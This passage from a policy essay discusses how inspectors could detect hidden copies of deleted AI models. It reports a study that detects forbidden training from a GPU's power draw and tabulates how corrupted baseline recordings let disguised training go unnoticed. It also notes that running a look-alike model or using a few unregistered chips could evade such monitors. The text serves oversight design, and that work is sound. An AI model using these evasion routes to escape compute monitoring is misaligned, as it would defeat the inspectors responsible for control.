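A hidden copy can do little harm until somebody runs it, so the other fallback is to monitor computers. Barnett suggests that inspectors could look for forbidden kinds of computation or check that chips run only approved models.

Inspectors can audit logs, re-run samples, or classify a data centre's work from outside by its power draw and network traffic, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report. The outside methods reveal the least about the developer's secrets, but are hard to make reliable against someone trying to cheat.

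The most recent test of an outside method gave encouraging results within narrow limits. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The operator declares what the chip is doing, in this case generating text, reading prompts or idling. A program learns the current patterns of those activities and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training among ordinary text generation. The program caught all 188 that counted, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Only about half an hour of that was text generation, so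 the false-alarm rate for a busy service is still uncertain.

The method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. The program learns what is normal from one set of recordings, and another set is used to set the alarm level. Kimpson also tested the method with bad recordings.

| Fault in the recordings | Result | Would the inspector notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets contain only text generation | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
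| Idling is missing from the first set but present in the second | All 188 bursts missed | Only by testing the monitor with known training |
| The operator slips 90 seconds of training into the second set | The best-disguised training missed completely | Probably not, because ordinary training still sets off the alarm |

Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and test the monitor with work that closely resembles the permitted kind. Earlier studies instead trained programs on labelled examples of cheating. Kimpson reports that two of them reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection of one disguise absent from their training examples fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other. An extra test in the second study raised detection to at least 98%. Kimpson did not try that disguise, and used one chip and a very small model, with 168 million weights.

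The main limitation for A and B is that all of these studies tried to detect training. A company with a hidden copy would mostly want to run it, and running one model looks much like running another. If A declared a safe model of the same size and design as the deleted one, the two would probably draw almost the same current. Kimpson did not test whether the method can distinguish two such models. Re-running a sample of the declared work would be a better check, because different weights give different answers.

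Running a model is also harder to police than training one because it takes few chips. At up to 700 watts for each H100, a training run on 10,000 chips draws about 7 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. Four H100s, enough for the compressed model, draw less than 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Limits on the links between chips can hinder large training runs but would hardly affect a single server. Barnett concludes that governments would have to supervise even small clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult, especially since smuggled chips leave no formal records.

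Monitoring the large data centres would still be worthwhile, because the owner of a hidden copy would earn less if it could run only on a few unregistered chips. If that cut the copy's value from $100 million to $20 million, then with a one in four chance of discovery, the deposit needed would fall from $400 million to $80 million. But this deposit is based on what the cheater hopes to earn, so it doesn't account for misuse such as helping somebody design a virus, for which a single server might be enough.
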